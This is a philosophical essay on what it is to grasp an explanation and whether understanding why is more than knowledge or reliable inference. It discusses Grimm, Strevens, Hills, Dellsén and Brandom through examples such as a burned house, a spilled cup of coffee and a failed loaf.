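# What it is to grasp an explanation, and whether grasp is more than reliable inference

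## What grasping an explanation is supposed to add to knowing it

Understanding-why means understanding why something is the case, as Susan understands why the sky is blue in an example from Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*. Understanding a whole subject, such as quantum mechanics or the American Civil War, is a different topic and is not covered here. A view that goes back at least to Aristotle holds that people come to understand why something is the case by learning its causes. Someone who knows that an eclipse occurred, for example, comes to understand why it occurred by learning what caused it. Over the last few decades, a number of philosophers have objected that knowing the cause, or the correct explanation, is not enough, and that one must also *grasp* it. Philosophers still disagree about what this grasping is and whether it is anything beyond more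 knowledge.

In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm retells the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's well-known case against the older view. A family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, the chief says that faulty wiring caused the fire, and the boy believes him. The chief is reliable and the boy can follow his words, so the boy seems to have explanatory knowledge (knowledge that one thing is so because of another) from the chief's testimony. Yet Pritchard denies that the boy understands why the house burned down, because the boy "has no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire".

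Grimm doubts the case because a small child may have so dim an idea of wiring that he doesn't really believe what the chief told him, and then he doesn't know it either. But adults can also know an explanation without grasping it. Pritchard (2016), in *Seeing It for Oneself*, describes a woman who asks an expert about the tides and is told that the moon's gravity moves them. She has a broad idea of what gravity is, so she understands the answer and comes to know that it is true. She may still be baffled about how the moon's pull could do that to the sea, and Pritchard expects her to go on asking questions. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, describes a driver whose gauges go dead in a 1991 Volkswagen. A mechanic blames a bad ignition switch, and the driver has excellent reason to agree but no idea how a switch could have that effect.

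Some philosophers reply that the boy and the driver do understand a little. Even so, an electrician who inspects the ruins of the house has something the boy lacks, and philosophers need to describe what it is.

### The simple view

Understanding is usually described in terms of "grasp". In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) states what he calls the simple view, that to understand why a phenomenon occurs is to grasp a correct explanation of it. For Strevens, an explanation is a set of propositions with a certain structure, such as an argument from laws of nature to the phenomenon. To grasp the explanation, one must grasp both that the propositions are true and that they stand in the right structure.

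Strevens argues that someone can know every proposition in an explanation, and know that they fit together, without understanding what the explanation explains. He asks the reader to pretend that Newton's theory of gravity is correct and to imagine someone who knows Newton's laws and also knows, from a reliable informant, that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. If she cannot see how the one set of laws entails the other, Strevens says, she doesn't understand why Kepler's laws hold. She needs to apprehend the connection directly. He offers no theory of that apprehension, and calls the question of its nature "perhaps the deepest in all philosophy".

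The simple view is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't explain what grasp is. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) calls "grasp" a placeholder for whatever relation between a mind and an explanation produces understanding. Read that way, the simple view is close to true by definition. It rules anything out only once a theory of grasp specifies the relation, and the rival theories specify it very differently.

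"Grasping" came into the recent debate as a metaphor, and for some years few people tried to explain it. In 2001, Linda Zagzebski described understanding as seeing how pieces of information hang together. Jonathan Kvanvig, in a 2003 book, wrote of "the internal seeing or appreciating of explanatory relationships in a body of information". Both argued that understanding is not a kind of knowledge, against philosophers of science such as Peter Lipton, who thought it was just knowledge of causes. Grimm (2005), who quotes Kvanvig's phrase in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, complained that what the seeing or grasping involves is "usually left to the imagination".

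Ordinary language lends some support to the distinction between knowing why and understanding why. In *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, Hannon reports Alison Hills's observation that French, German, Russian, Hebrew and several other languages separate the two, much as English does. Hannon treats this as only suggestive. The two verbs might mark different states or different degrees of the same state.

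### Abilities and episodes

Part of the trouble is that "grasp" fits two quite different sorts of mental state. A dispositional state is one that a person can be in while asleep, or while thinking about something else: a sleeping electrician still knows what a fuse is. An occurrent state is an episode, something going on in the mind at a particular time, such as noticing a smell of smoke. Abilities are dispositional, and so is know-how, which is knowing how to do something, such as tracing a fault in a circuit. (Philosophers disagree about whether know-how is at bottom knowledge of facts. The answer matters to anyone who wants to contrast grasp as an ability with grasp as knowledge.)

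Some uses of the word "grasp" plainly refer to an episode. Bourget, in *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, remarks that everyone knows that life is short but most people don't fully grasp it, and that most people know, but *seldom* grasp, that children are starving around the world. A standing ability isn't something a person has seldom. Grasp in these examples comes and goes, which makes it look more like phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like to be in a mental state. The earlier of Strevens's two papers explains grasp through the example of somebody "entirely conscious" of a cat, a mat and the relation between them, while the later one treats grasp as an ability.

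### Three questions that run together

Whether grasping an explanation takes more than knowing it depends on how much "knowing the explanation" covers. If it means knowing one sentence of the form "A because of B", the boy knows the explanation and still lacks something. But one can also know how insulation wears through, how a damaged wire heats up and why timber catches fire. Someone who says that grasp is only knowledge may mean all of this knowledge, while someone who says that grasp is more may be thinking of the single sentence, so they need not disagree about the boy.

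Grimm's argument goes further. Suppose a teacher tells a student that a certain proof explains a theorem, then that the key to the proof is that one element is divisible by another, then how that bears on the next step, and so on. The student trusts the teacher and accepts each claim. Grimm holds that however many claims she accepts this way, she may still not see how the theorem depends on any of them. The argument is persuasive about claims accepted one at a time on a teacher's word, but it doesn't show that no form of knowledge would supply what she lacks. Grimm himself concludes that understanding is a kind of knowledge, one in which believing is richer than mere assent.

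Whether grasp is more than reliable inferential ability is a separate question. Philosophers use "reliable inferential ability" to mean a stable disposition to draw correct conclusions from a content, in new cases as well as familiar ones. Whether grasp requires phenomenal consciousness is a third question.

A single example distinguishes the three. An electrician has investigated hundreds of fires, including the one at the boy's house. An insurer calls to ask whether a newer circuit breaker would have prevented it, and whether the same fault would be as dangerous in a brick building. She answers immediately and correctly while thinking about something else, without calling to mind how current heats a wire. Does she, at that moment, grasp why the house burned down?

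One view is that she grasps the explanation and differs from the boy only in how much she knows. A second is that she grasps it because she can answer the questions, a skill that no stock of facts would replace. A third is that it depends on how she gets her answers. If she works from a mental model of the circuit, she grasps the explanation, but if she has memorized a table long enough to cover every question, she doesn't, however reliable she is. On this view, grasp requires more than inferential ability, but it doesn't require consciousness. A fourth view is that she grasps the explanation only when she stops and brings it to mind.

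The second and third questions constrain each other a little. If grasp requires consciousness, it exceeds inferential ability only if something without consciousness, perhaps a machine, could draw all the right conclusions. Someone who thinks only conscious beings could be that reliable can hold that grasp requires consciousness but doesn't exceed inferential ability.

### What an account of grasp has to explain

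Any account of what the simple view leaves out has to fit some facts that nearly everyone in the debate accepts, at least as appearances. These concern testimony and rote learning, degrees of grasp, the use of grasp in reasoning and action, and mistakes about whether one has it.

Testimony does sometimes pass on understanding. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person arrives late for a meeting and says "traffic", and the hearer now understands why they are late, apparently from one word. This probably works because the hearer already knows how traffic delays people, whereas the boy in the fire case knows nothing comparable to connect with the word "wiring". An account of grasp should identify what the hearer has that the boy lacks.

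Rote learning is a harder test, because the rote learner can solve problems. Strevens describes a student of elementary physics who has to explain why a block slides down a frictionless slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down. The block presses on the slope, and the slope pushes back at right angles to its surface. The sum of that push and gravity points along the slope. Beginners find it hard to believe that a passive slab pushes anything, and they leave the force out or draw its arrow in the wrong place. With enough drill, a student can learn to draw it correctly on any exam question about slopes. She then knows the explanation and is reliable, but Strevens says there is still something about that force she doesn't fully grasp.

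The example of the drilled student leaves open whether reliable inference that extends to new cases would amount to grasp, because the student is reliable only in familiar ones. Strevens contrasts this student with one who places such forces correctly in unfamiliar set-ups but has no deeper explanation of why solid things push back. Newton was in that position, and Strevens finds no lack of grasp in it. Knowing a definition is not enough for grasp either. Strevens imagines a biology student who can recite the definition of "effective population" (roughly, an adjusted population size that makes a simplified model give accurate answers) but has no idea how to use it in a problem.

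Grasp also comes in degrees, unlike knowledge of a single fact on the orthodox conception. *Is Understanding Reducible?* compares someone who learns from reliable testimony that faulty wiring burned the house down with an electrician who works it out from the scene and from experience. Both know why the house burned down, but the electrician understands it better. The paper recommends arguing from such comparisons rather than from flat verdicts about who understands. The standard for understanding why the climate is changing may be lower in a school class than at an academic conference, but the climate scientist understands it better than the pupil in either setting. This advice is useful for the fire case, where much of the disagreement over whether the boy "really" understands may be about how high the standard should be.

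Grasp is also supposed to be useful. Grimm points out that a person who can tell how an outcome would change if its causes were different is well placed to bring about what she wants and avoid what she doesn't. Bourget describes a different benefit, which is that grasping that life is short can lead someone who already knew it to reconsider how to spend her life. It isn't obvious that a single relation provides both benefits. The electrician's skill with circuits explains her good predictions, but a person could reason impeccably about life expectancy and never change her plans.

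Lastly, people can think they have grasped an explanation when they haven't, for example because the explanation is false. Grimm imagines someone who finds a warm refrigerator unplugged and thinks he understands why it stopped. In fact a short circuit stopped it, and somebody unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. However clear the explanation seems to him, he doesn't understand why the refrigerator stopped. This verdict fits the distinction that the philosopher of science Henk de Regt draws between understanding and the feeling of understanding.

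The psychologist Frank Keil has drawn attention to a different mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often believe that they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken. The man with the refrigerator firmly believes a false explanation, so he fails the simple view's requirement that the explanation be correct. A person who has never worked out what the pedals do may have no complete explanation at all, and hasn't noticed. Theories that treat grasp as an ability can explain this fairly easily, since people often misjudge their own abilities. A theory that treats it as a conscious experience must also account for how anyone could be wrong about having that experience.

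## Grasp as seeing how one thing depends on another

On the modal account, grasping an explanation means appreciating how some things would vary if others did. Grimm introduces the idea with an example in *Understanding*, a 2010 chapter for *The Routledge Companion to Epistemology*. A customer in a coffee shop sees a woman bump her table with her knee and spill her coffee. The customer understands why the coffee spilled, and this understanding has something to do with being able to identify the bump as the cause.

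Suppose he tells a friend that the coffee spilled because of the jostling. The friend trusts him and so comes to know the cause. But the friend might still be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. Grimm claims only that people who learn a cause from testimony could be unable to answer such questions, not that they usually are. He also claims that people who can answer them have done some mental work beyond accepting what they heard.

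Grimm explains mental grasp by comparing it to physical grasp. A person can grasp a baseball by closing a hand around it, or grasp a simple system of levers by moving one lever and watching what the other parts do. Grimm models mental grasp on the lever case. Grasping how the spill depended on the knock means being able to anticipate what would have happened if the knock had been gentler, had come from a fist, or had never happened. Grimm calls this a "modal sense or ability", where "modal" means concerning what could or must happen as well as what does.

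In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm claims that a person can know a cause by seeing how a change in one thing would lead, or fail to lead, to a change in another. A father might know that his son has hives and can't breathe easily, and also know that the boy has just eaten peanuts, without connecting the two. He could connect them by coming to know the proposition that the boy is having a reaction because he ate peanuts. Philosophers such as David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim took knowing a cause to be knowing a proposition of this kind. On Grimm's account, the father could instead see the dependence itself. Propositions can describe that dependence, but seeing it comes first. Grimm can therefore keep the old view that understanding is knowledge of causes, while agreeing that the friend's sort of knowledge may not be enough.

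### Interventions and what-if questions

Grimm borrows the idea of a what-if question from the philosopher of science James Woodward. For Woodward (2000), an explanation shows how the outcome would change if someone manipulated the factors that explain it. The manipulation doesn't have to be possible in practice. Nobody can move the moon, for example, but the tides would be different if it were farther away.

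Woodward calls such a manipulation an intervention. It is idealized in that the supposed cause changes and nothing else does, except what follows from that change (Woodward 2007). Interventions distinguish dependence from mere correlation. Suppose the knock that spills the coffee also rattles the spoon in the saucer. Someone who has watched many spills could predict them quite well from the rattle, but stopping the rattle wouldn't keep the coffee in the cup.

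Woodward (1997) also requires an explanatory relation to be invariant, meaning that it stays the same while various other things change. It needn't be a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward allow it to have exceptions, provided that it correctly gives the result of at least some "testing interventions", which are interventions that would have changed the outcome.

*High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall 2016) summarizes this picture as the view that causal information explains precisely because people can use it to answer what-if questions. This is a theory of explanation and doesn't address minds, since a physics textbook can contain all the information. Grimm adds that grasp lies in a person's ability to work out the answers.

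### Eight questions about one spill

An example with invented numbers shows how much a person can miss by knowing only the actual cause. Suppose the coffee spills if and only if the knock has a force of at least 6 newtons and the cup is at least 80 percent full. The actual knock was 9 newtons and the cup was 90 percent full, so the coffee spilled. Ben has heard from a reliable friend that it spilled because of the knock. Maria knows the rule and can answer all eight of these questions.

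| What if there had been... | Force (newtons) | Cup full | Would it have spilled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. no knock? | 0 | 90% | No |
| 2. a slightly softer knock? | 7 | 90% | Yes |
| 3. a much softer knock? | 4 | 90% | No |
| 4. a harder knock? | 15 | 90% | Yes |
| 5. a half-full cup? | 9 | 50% | No |
| 6. a half-full cup and a harder knock? | 15 | 50% | No |
| 7. a brim-full cup and a much softer knock? | 4 | 100% | No |
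| 8. the same knock from a fist? | 9 | 90% | Yes |

Ben's information lets him answer the first question at most. Grimm suspects that nobody can really believe a causal claim without appreciating that a change in the cause would make some difference to the effect, so believing the claim may be enough to give Ben that answer. He can guess at the rest, and if he says "no" every time he will be right five times out of eight, so a respectable score doesn't by itself show that someone grasps much.

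Leila, a third person, has learned that it takes 6 newtons to spill the coffee but has never thought about how full the cup is. She answers six questions correctly and gets the two about half-full cups wrong. It seems natural to say that she grasps why the coffee spilled better than Ben does but not as well as Maria does. The modal account can explain why grasp comes in degrees, since people can answer more or fewer of the relevant questions.

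Questions 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7 describe testing interventions, because in each case the coffee would have stayed in the cup. The other three do not change the outcome, but they can still expose a misunderstanding. Someone who thought only knees could spill coffee would get the last one wrong.

Maria may have no idea why it takes 6 newtons. Pritchard would probably complain that she doesn't see *how* a knock spills coffee, just as the boy doesn't see how wiring starts a fire. Grimm answers that this, too, is a matter of degree. He thinks he understands why his eyes water when he chops onions, because he knows that the onions cause it, not the time of day or the color of his shirt. A chemist who knows about the sulfur compounds in onions understands it better, and can add that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect and that an onion bred without them wouldn't. Grimm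 says that if he had to know the chemistry to understand at all, it would be hard to explain why the chemist doesn't have to know the underlying physics.

I see no difference between the two demands in the coffee case either. Unlike Maria, someone who knows how liquids slosh can say what would happen with a narrower cup or a thicker drink.

### The comparison with arithmetic

To support the claim that what a person grasps is the dependence itself, Grimm turns to a priori knowledge, which is knowledge that doesn't rest on experience. The argument has four steps:

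1. Someone who trusts a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 knows a necessary truth, but doesn't know it a priori.
2. If she also accepts on trust that the sum is *necessarily* 293, she still doesn't know it a priori.
3. So she doesn't need another proposition. She needs to see, of the sum of 207 and 86, that it could not be anything else, and what she then sees is a relation between numbers.
4. Knowledge of causes divides in the same way, into accepting a causal proposition on good grounds and seeing how the effect depends on the cause.

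The point about the calculator is hard to dispute. For readers who can't imagine taking such an easy sum on trust, Grimm suggests a more difficult example, that the continuum hypothesis is independent of ordinary set theory.

It also seems right that adding the word "necessarily" doesn't help. But suppose someone works the sum out by adding 200 and 80, then 7 and 6, and then the two results. Most philosophers would say that she knows the answer a priori, yet she may never have wondered whether it could have been different. The trusting person may lack a piece of reasoning rather than a view of necessity.

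The third step is the weakest. Grimm relies here on the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who assumed in a 1998 book that the objects of a priori knowledge are propositions and later called this "a serious mistake". BonJour changed his mind because of a point that Paul Boghossian drew from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, which is much the same as Grimm's point about the student who takes every step of a proof on trust. This point doesn't rule out that what one sees is a proposition. Someone who trusts the calculator might come to know the same proposition in a better way, by working out the sum.

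Seeing a causal connection is less like seeing an arithmetical one than it appears. In arithmetic a person sees that the result could not have been different, whereas in the coffee shop she sees that it could have been, and under what conditions. She can also work out the sum just by thinking, but she can't find out that way that it takes 6 newtons to spill this coffee. Grimm says his view of causes doesn't depend on his view of the a priori. The comparison still supports a more modest claim, that a person can accept that two things are related without seeing how.

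### Spaces of possibility and models of dependence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Nozick suggested in 1981 that explanation shows a thing's actual connections, while understanding places it in "a network of possibility". Soazig Le Bihan's *Enlightening falsehoods* develops a view of this kind. On this view, someone has some understanding of a phenomenon if they know how to find their way around part of its possibility space. This space consists of all the structures of dependence that could give rise to all or part of the phenomenon, and of the relations between those structures.

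Le Bihan describes three levels of this skill, which can be illustrated with gases. A student might know how molecules without size or mutual attraction, as in the ideal gas model, would produce the behavior of a thin gas. She might also know what changes when the molecules have size and attract one another, as in the van der Waals model, which also accounts for the change from gas to liquid. Finally, she might know the constraints that every possible structure must satisfy. One such constraint is the third law of thermodynamics, that entropy approaches zero as temperature does. The ideal gas law conflicts with this, so it can't hold near absolute zero.

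Grimm's customer has to see how the spill depended on the knock in the actual world. Le Bihan's student gains understanding from structures that exist only in other possible worlds, and gains more by comparing those structures. For example, the student gains understanding by knowing how a gas whose molecules had no size would behave, even though no real gas has such molecules.

Finnur Dellsén's account in *Beyond Explanation* stays closer to the actual world. He is concerned with understanding a phenomenon, such as gravity, rather than understanding why something is the case, but he also makes dependence central. A person understands a phenomenon if she grasps a good enough model of what it depends on, what depends on it, and what has nothing to do with it. Such a model can be more or less comprehensive and more or less accurate. Leila's model of the spill isn't very comprehensive because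 it leaves out how full the cup was. Someone who thinks that only knees spill coffee has an inaccurate model. Dellsén explains the use of idealized models in science by arguing that it is sometimes worth giving up a little of one quality for more of the other.

Unlike Grimm, Dellsén holds that people can gain understanding without an explanation. For example, the sun and the moon look almost the same size in the sky by coincidence. The sun is about 400 times as wide as the moon and about 400 times as far away. Astronomers long suspected a connection between the apparent sizes. Dellsén argues that someone who learns that the match is a coincidence understands these sizes a little better, because she now knows that neither depends on the other.

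Dellsén is neutral, however, about what grasp itself is. He uses the word as shorthand for whatever relation the mind has to a model, and he allows that a person might represent the model with a set of propositions. So he specifies what people must grasp and how good their model must be, but his account leaves open whether grasp is more than knowing many propositions about dependence.

Dellsén's account may also require too little. Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, object that a model of this sort shows which things depend on which, but not how. Their example is a standard pair of equations for lynx and hare populations. The equations show that the two populations cycle, with a rise in hares followed by a rise in lynx. A diagram showing only that each population affects the other leaves this out. In the coffee case, someone could know that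 the spill depended on the force and the fill level, but not on which part of the body struck the table. That is enough to answer question 8. If she also assumes that a harder knock never prevents a spill, she can answer questions 1 and 4, but she needs the thresholds to answer the other five. Linnemann and Michels propose to repair Dellsén's account with more finely graded variables of the kind Woodward uses, which would bring it closer to Maria's rule.

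### Memorized answers and the metaphor of seeing

Ben could get all eight questions right by memorizing Maria's answers, but he couldn't answer a new question, such as one about an 8-newton knock and a cup 85 percent full. He could memorize a longer list, though. A list that paired every whole number of newtons from 0 to 20 with every fill level from empty to full, in steps of 10 percent, would have only 231 entries.

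Whether Ben would then grasp why the coffee spilled depends on which of Grimm's formulations one accepts. In the 2010 chapter, Grimm writes that to grasp how the parts of a system depend on one another *is* to be able to anticipate how changes in one part will affect another. By that standard, Ben grasps the dependence for the changes his list covers. In the later paper, Grimm says that someone who sees the dependence will "characteristically" be able to answer what-if questions. The answers are then a sign of grasp, and one could still deny that Ben has it. Le Bihan looks for further signs, such as recognizing the same type of structure in a different setting. Maria might realize that an open tin of paint in a moving van will behave much like the coffee, but Ben's list doesn't cover paint.

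If the answers are only a sign of seeing, though, Grimm has to say what seeing is, because "seeing" is as much a metaphor as "grasping". His fullest reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports from a 2017 paper, uses the idea of a causal map, a diagram in which each point stands for a variable and each arrow for a dependence. Grimm calls such maps "mobile" because the variables can take different values. To take up the map properly, a person must be able to change one value in her mind and anticipate what happens to the others. Maria can imagine lowering the force from 9 newtons to 4 and work out that the coffee would stay in the cup.

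This description is much less metaphorical, but it also makes seeing look like a kind of inference. On this description, Maria differs from Ben because she derives her answers from a representation of the dependence, while he looks his up. She doesn't need to have any particular conscious experience while she does it.

Emily Sullivan, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, doubts that abilities of this sort make understanding psychologically special. To know that a traffic light is red, a driver must be able to track its color, so that she would have believed something else if it had been green. This ability responds to change, but what she knows is an ordinary proposition. The comparison isn't exact, because the driver has to look at the light, while Maria can say what would have happened in cases that never occurred. Still, it weakens the argument that because grasp involves a modal ability,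 what one grasps is not a proposition.

### Dependences that don't exist

People can also seem to see a dependence where there is none. Grimm imagines a shaman in the coffee shop who sees the knock and the spill but thinks the cup spilled because he willed it to. People have always humored him, so he has good, though misleading, reasons to believe in his powers. He "sees" that the coffee would have stayed in the cup if he hadn't willed it to spill.

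Grimm responds that the shaman has subjective understanding, since he grasps a story that fits everything else he believes, but lacks objective understanding, which also requires the story to be more or less correct. If the shaman thinks that his will was enough, he will answer "yes" to all eight questions and get five wrong. He can't discover these errors from his own sense of how things depend on one another, which may be just as vivid as Maria's.

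The shaman's case also counts against the claim that a person grasps the dependence itself, because in his case there is no dependence to grasp. In a footnote to the later paper, Grimm concedes that it might be better to call the object of understanding a mental model of the relations we take to exist. John Greco offers a way to keep both ideas by distinguishing what a person understands from the representation through which she understands it. A map of Manhattan helps a visitor understand how the streets are laid out, but the object of her understanding is the streets. On this view, the shaman has a working representation, but the dependence it represents doesn't exist.

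Le Bihan is more generous to false theories. She considers two theories that fit all the evidence equally well but cannot both be true, such as the versions of quantum mechanics that derive from David Bohm and Hugh Everett. Experts on each can find their way around their own theory equally well, and Le Bihan sees no reason to think that the experts who happen to be right understand the phenomena better. Her argument is persuasive about how well the experts grasp their theories, but less so about understanding-why. If a physicist asks why an experiment came out as it did, the two theories give incompatible answers, and someone who accepts a false one seems to be in the same position as the man with the unplugged refrigerator.

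### Explanations that aren't causal

Some explanations don't seem to mention causes. Grimm takes two examples from David-Hillel Ruben: St. Francis was a good man because he was benevolent, and a painting is beautiful because of its color composition. St. Francis's benevolence was part of his goodness, not a cause of it.

Grimm is willing either to stretch the word "cause" to cover such cases or to speak of dependence in general, with causal dependence as one kind. Kim had already listed other kinds of dependence. Xanthippe's becoming a widow depended on the death of Socrates, and the properties of a whole can depend on those of its parts. What-if questions still make sense here, since if Socrates had lived, Xanthippe would not have been a widow that day. Woodward's interventions fit these cases less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*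 says that interventionists need not deny that non-causal explanations exist, but the version of interventionism it describes doesn't try to cover them.

Mathematics is the hardest case. A teacher who can't divide 23 pupils into pairs because 23 is odd can still ask what would have happened with 24. But a student who wants to know why a theorem is true can't sensibly ask what would have happened if it had been false, because it couldn't have been. She can ask where the proof would break down without one of its assumptions. If she can answer, she has seen how one step follows from another, which a student who merely trusts the proof has not. But seeing this is hard to tell apart from being able to draw the inference.

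## Grasp as a set of abilities to explain, infer and apply

Grimm compares grasping an explanation to moving a lever and watching what the other parts do. In "Understanding Why" (*Noûs*, 2016), Alison Hills starts from a similar comparison, to holding a ball. Someone who holds a ball controls it and can turn it over, throw it or pass it to her other hand whenever she likes. Hills thinks that a person who grasps why something is so has the same kind of control over the relationship between the fact and the reason for it, and can explain that relationship, draw conclusions from it and apply it elsewhere. Hills calls this cognitive control and describes it as a set of six abilities.

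Hills also requires the person to judge correctly that the fact is so and that the reason explains it. The man with the unplugged refrigerator could have explained his theory fluently, but he would still fail Hills's test.

### The six abilities

Hills writes *p* for the fact, *q* for the reason, and *p′* and *q′* for a similar but not identical fact and its reason. Hills (2013) gives the same six abilities for moral cases in *Moral Testimony*, but they are easier to see in an everyday case.

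Nadia's loaf failed to rise (*p*) because she mixed the yeast with boiling water (*q*). Yeast is alive. It feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which inflates the dough. Boiling water kills it. Her brother's yogurt stayed liquid (*p′*) because he stirred the starter culture into milk he had just heated to 85 °C (*q′*). The bacteria in the culture would have soured and thickened the milk, but the heat killed them.

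| Ability | What Nadia can do if she has it |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of *p* | Follow a baker who tells her that boiling water kills yeast |
| Explain *p* in her own words | Tell a friend what went wrong without reciting the baker's sentences |
| Infer *p* from *q* | Conclude from the boiling water that the loaf will stay flat |
| Infer *p′* from *q′* | Conclude from the hot milk that the yogurt won't set |
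| Given *p*, give the explanation *q* | Trace the flat loaf to the boiling water |
| Given *p′*, give the explanation *q′* | Trace the liquid yogurt to the hot milk |

Hills requires only that the person can do these things in the right sort of circumstances, so Nadia doesn't lose her grasp when she falls asleep or loses her voice. The qualification also matters for the last two abilities in the table. A flat loaf alone doesn't show that the water was too hot, since the yeast might have been old or the kitchen cold. The right circumstances must therefore include some access to the facts, such as the recipe.

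Some of the six abilities are much easier to acquire than others. Suppose Nadia's young nephew has learned one sentence, that the loaf didn't rise because she used boiling water. He can mention the boiling water when asked why the loaf didn't rise, and if he hears that she has used boiling water again, he can say that the next loaf won't rise either, all without knowing what yeast is.

He would fail on the yogurt case, and he might also fail on a chocolate cake. Many chocolate cake recipes call for boiling water, and the cakes still rise because baking powder isn't alive, so heat can't kill it. A child who has learned only that boiling water stops things from rising will get the cake wrong. Being able to handle similar cases therefore includes noticing when a case only looks similar.

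### Knowing why without being able to judge new cases

Hills argues that a person can know why something is so without having cognitive control. In her best-known example, as Palmira presents it in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, Mary has thought a lot about vegetarianism and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern animal farming is cruel. Eleanor accepts this. If Mary is right, Eleanor now seems to know why eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor may have no idea what to think about eggs from hens that live outdoors, or about a wild deer that a hunter kills with one shot, whereas Mary can work out what her reason implies in each case.

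Mary's reason matters to the example. In another version, which Sliwa discusses, Eleanor realizes that eating meat raises moral issues and takes a friend's word that it is wrong instead of thinking further. Hills calls this pure testimony, meaning testimony without reasons. Eleanor then knows at most *that* eating meat is wrong, so this version can't show that knowing *why* it is wrong falls short of understanding.

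Hills (2015) makes the same point about charity in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*. Someone who grasps why giving to charity is good can explain that it helps people in great need. She can also say what follows if there are other ways of helping, or if the charity is not very efficient. A person who has merely heard the reason from a friend might repeat it correctly but keep giving to a charity that spends nearly all its money on its offices.

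A third example, from the philosopher Karen Jones, shows that a person can have some of these abilities without others. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and racism but recognizes only the most blatant instances. When someone explains why a subtler remark is sexist, he can sometimes see that it is, but he is bad at applying the word to new cases. Jones concludes that Peter should sometimes take other people's word about what is sexist. For Hills's purposes, Peter can follow at least some explanations but can't extend them.

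In *Moral Testimony*, Hills distinguishes understanding why from knowing why on the ground that a person can know why *p* without being able to explain *p′* or infer *p′* from *q′*. The example of Nadia's nephew suggests that she is right to rely on these two abilities, because someone who knows a single sentence of the form "*p* because of *q*" can already do much of what the other abilities require.

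Hills also compares understanding to know-how. It is hard to learn to swim from a description, and Hills thinks it is usually just as hard to acquire understanding from being told a reason. Both take practice, which would explain why Eleanor can pick up Mary's reason from a sentence but not Mary's skill in using it. Emily Sullivan, however, argues that the abilities involved in understanding are not know-how.

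Someone who understands from the one word "traffic" why a person is late is not a counterexample, because he has already had the practice. Also, not every conversation consists of one person deferring to another. Boyd argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when speaker and hearer cooperate. If Eleanor asked Mary about the hens and the deer and tried out answers on her, Eleanor might well gain some of Mary's control.

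Sliwa explains the difference between the two women more simply, by saying that Mary knows more. Mary can distinguish several ways in which farming might be cruel, and she knows which of them are real. The example doesn't rule out this explanation, since it shows only that knowing one explanatory sentence is not enough.

### Understanding better and knowing better

Hills finds further evidence in the way people talk. We say that a baker understands why the loaf stayed flat better than Nadia does, or that somebody's understanding is deep or shallow. Hills denies that knowing why varies in quality like this. One historian may know more of the reasons for a war than another, but that is a difference in quantity. If understanding why were the same state as knowing why, it would be strange for only one of them to vary in quality. Abilities do vary in quality, since one person can be better than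 another at explaining or inferring.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because "You know better than anyone why she left" is also good English. That sentence may mean only that the hearer has more information, in which case Hills's distinction still holds. But then "understands better" might also mean only "has more information" in many of the sentences that seemed to support her.

Sliwa uses other sentences, several of which Palmira discusses, to suggest that understanding why and knowing why are the same. For example, it sounds contradictory to say that someone understands why Stalin was evil but doesn't know why. And if Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why, it seems natural to conclude that there is something about it she doesn't know.

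Palmira replies that speakers assume knowing why and understanding why are identical, which would explain how Sliwa's sentences sound even if the assumption is false. But this reply fits badly with Hills's evidence. If speakers assumed the two were identical, "she knows why better than he does" ought to sound as natural as "she understands why better than he does". So a philosopher who uses Palmira's explanation to dismiss Sliwa's sentences can't also rely heavily on Hills's.

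### Concepts as places in a network of inferences

Petkov (2021) reports in *The Degrees of Understanding and the Inferential Component of Understanding* that philosophers in the recent debate mostly agree that at least one core component of understanding is inferential. Robert Brandom had already developed this idea for concepts in his 1994 book *Making It Explicit*. For Brandom, to grasp a concept is to be able to place it in a network of inferences, by telling what follows from applying it, what would justify applying it and what it rules out.

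Brandom's stock example is a parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it can't conclude that the thing is colored or that it isn't green, so it doesn't have the concept. The inferences that matter to Brandom don't all depend on formal logic. Someone who knows what "west" and "east" mean can go straight from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" to "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh". In his later work, Ludwig Wittgenstein had similarly connected understanding the rule for a series of numbers with being able to continue the series, not with having a particular experience on hearing the rule.

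Brandom's view fits Hills's account, but it casts doubt on the contrast she draws between Eleanor and Mary. If Eleanor can draw hardly any conclusions from the claim that animal farming is cruel, then by Brandom's standard she has a poor grasp of the concept of cruelty. In that case she may not know Mary's explanation, and so would not be an example of someone who knows why without understanding.

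Newman (2013), in *EMU and inference*, answers an objection of this kind with an example from his logic classes. A student knows what "not both A and B" and "if A, then not B" mean, and has learned from her teacher that the first entails the second. She may still not see how until she reasons that if A is true, B can't be, because they aren't both true. Newman says that this takes many students serious work, and cites their midterm exams as evidence. Knowing what a sentence means can't plausibly require having made every inference it allows. A person can therefore have every concept in an explanation and know that its parts are connected without grasping how.

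This is convincing for derivations with several steps, but harder to apply to the boy whose house burned down. He can't infer heat from faulty wiring, and a follower of Brandom could count the ability to make that inference as part of having the concept of faulty wiring. There may be no sharp boundary between inferences that belong to the concepts and those that belong to the explanation.

### How far an explanation has to stretch

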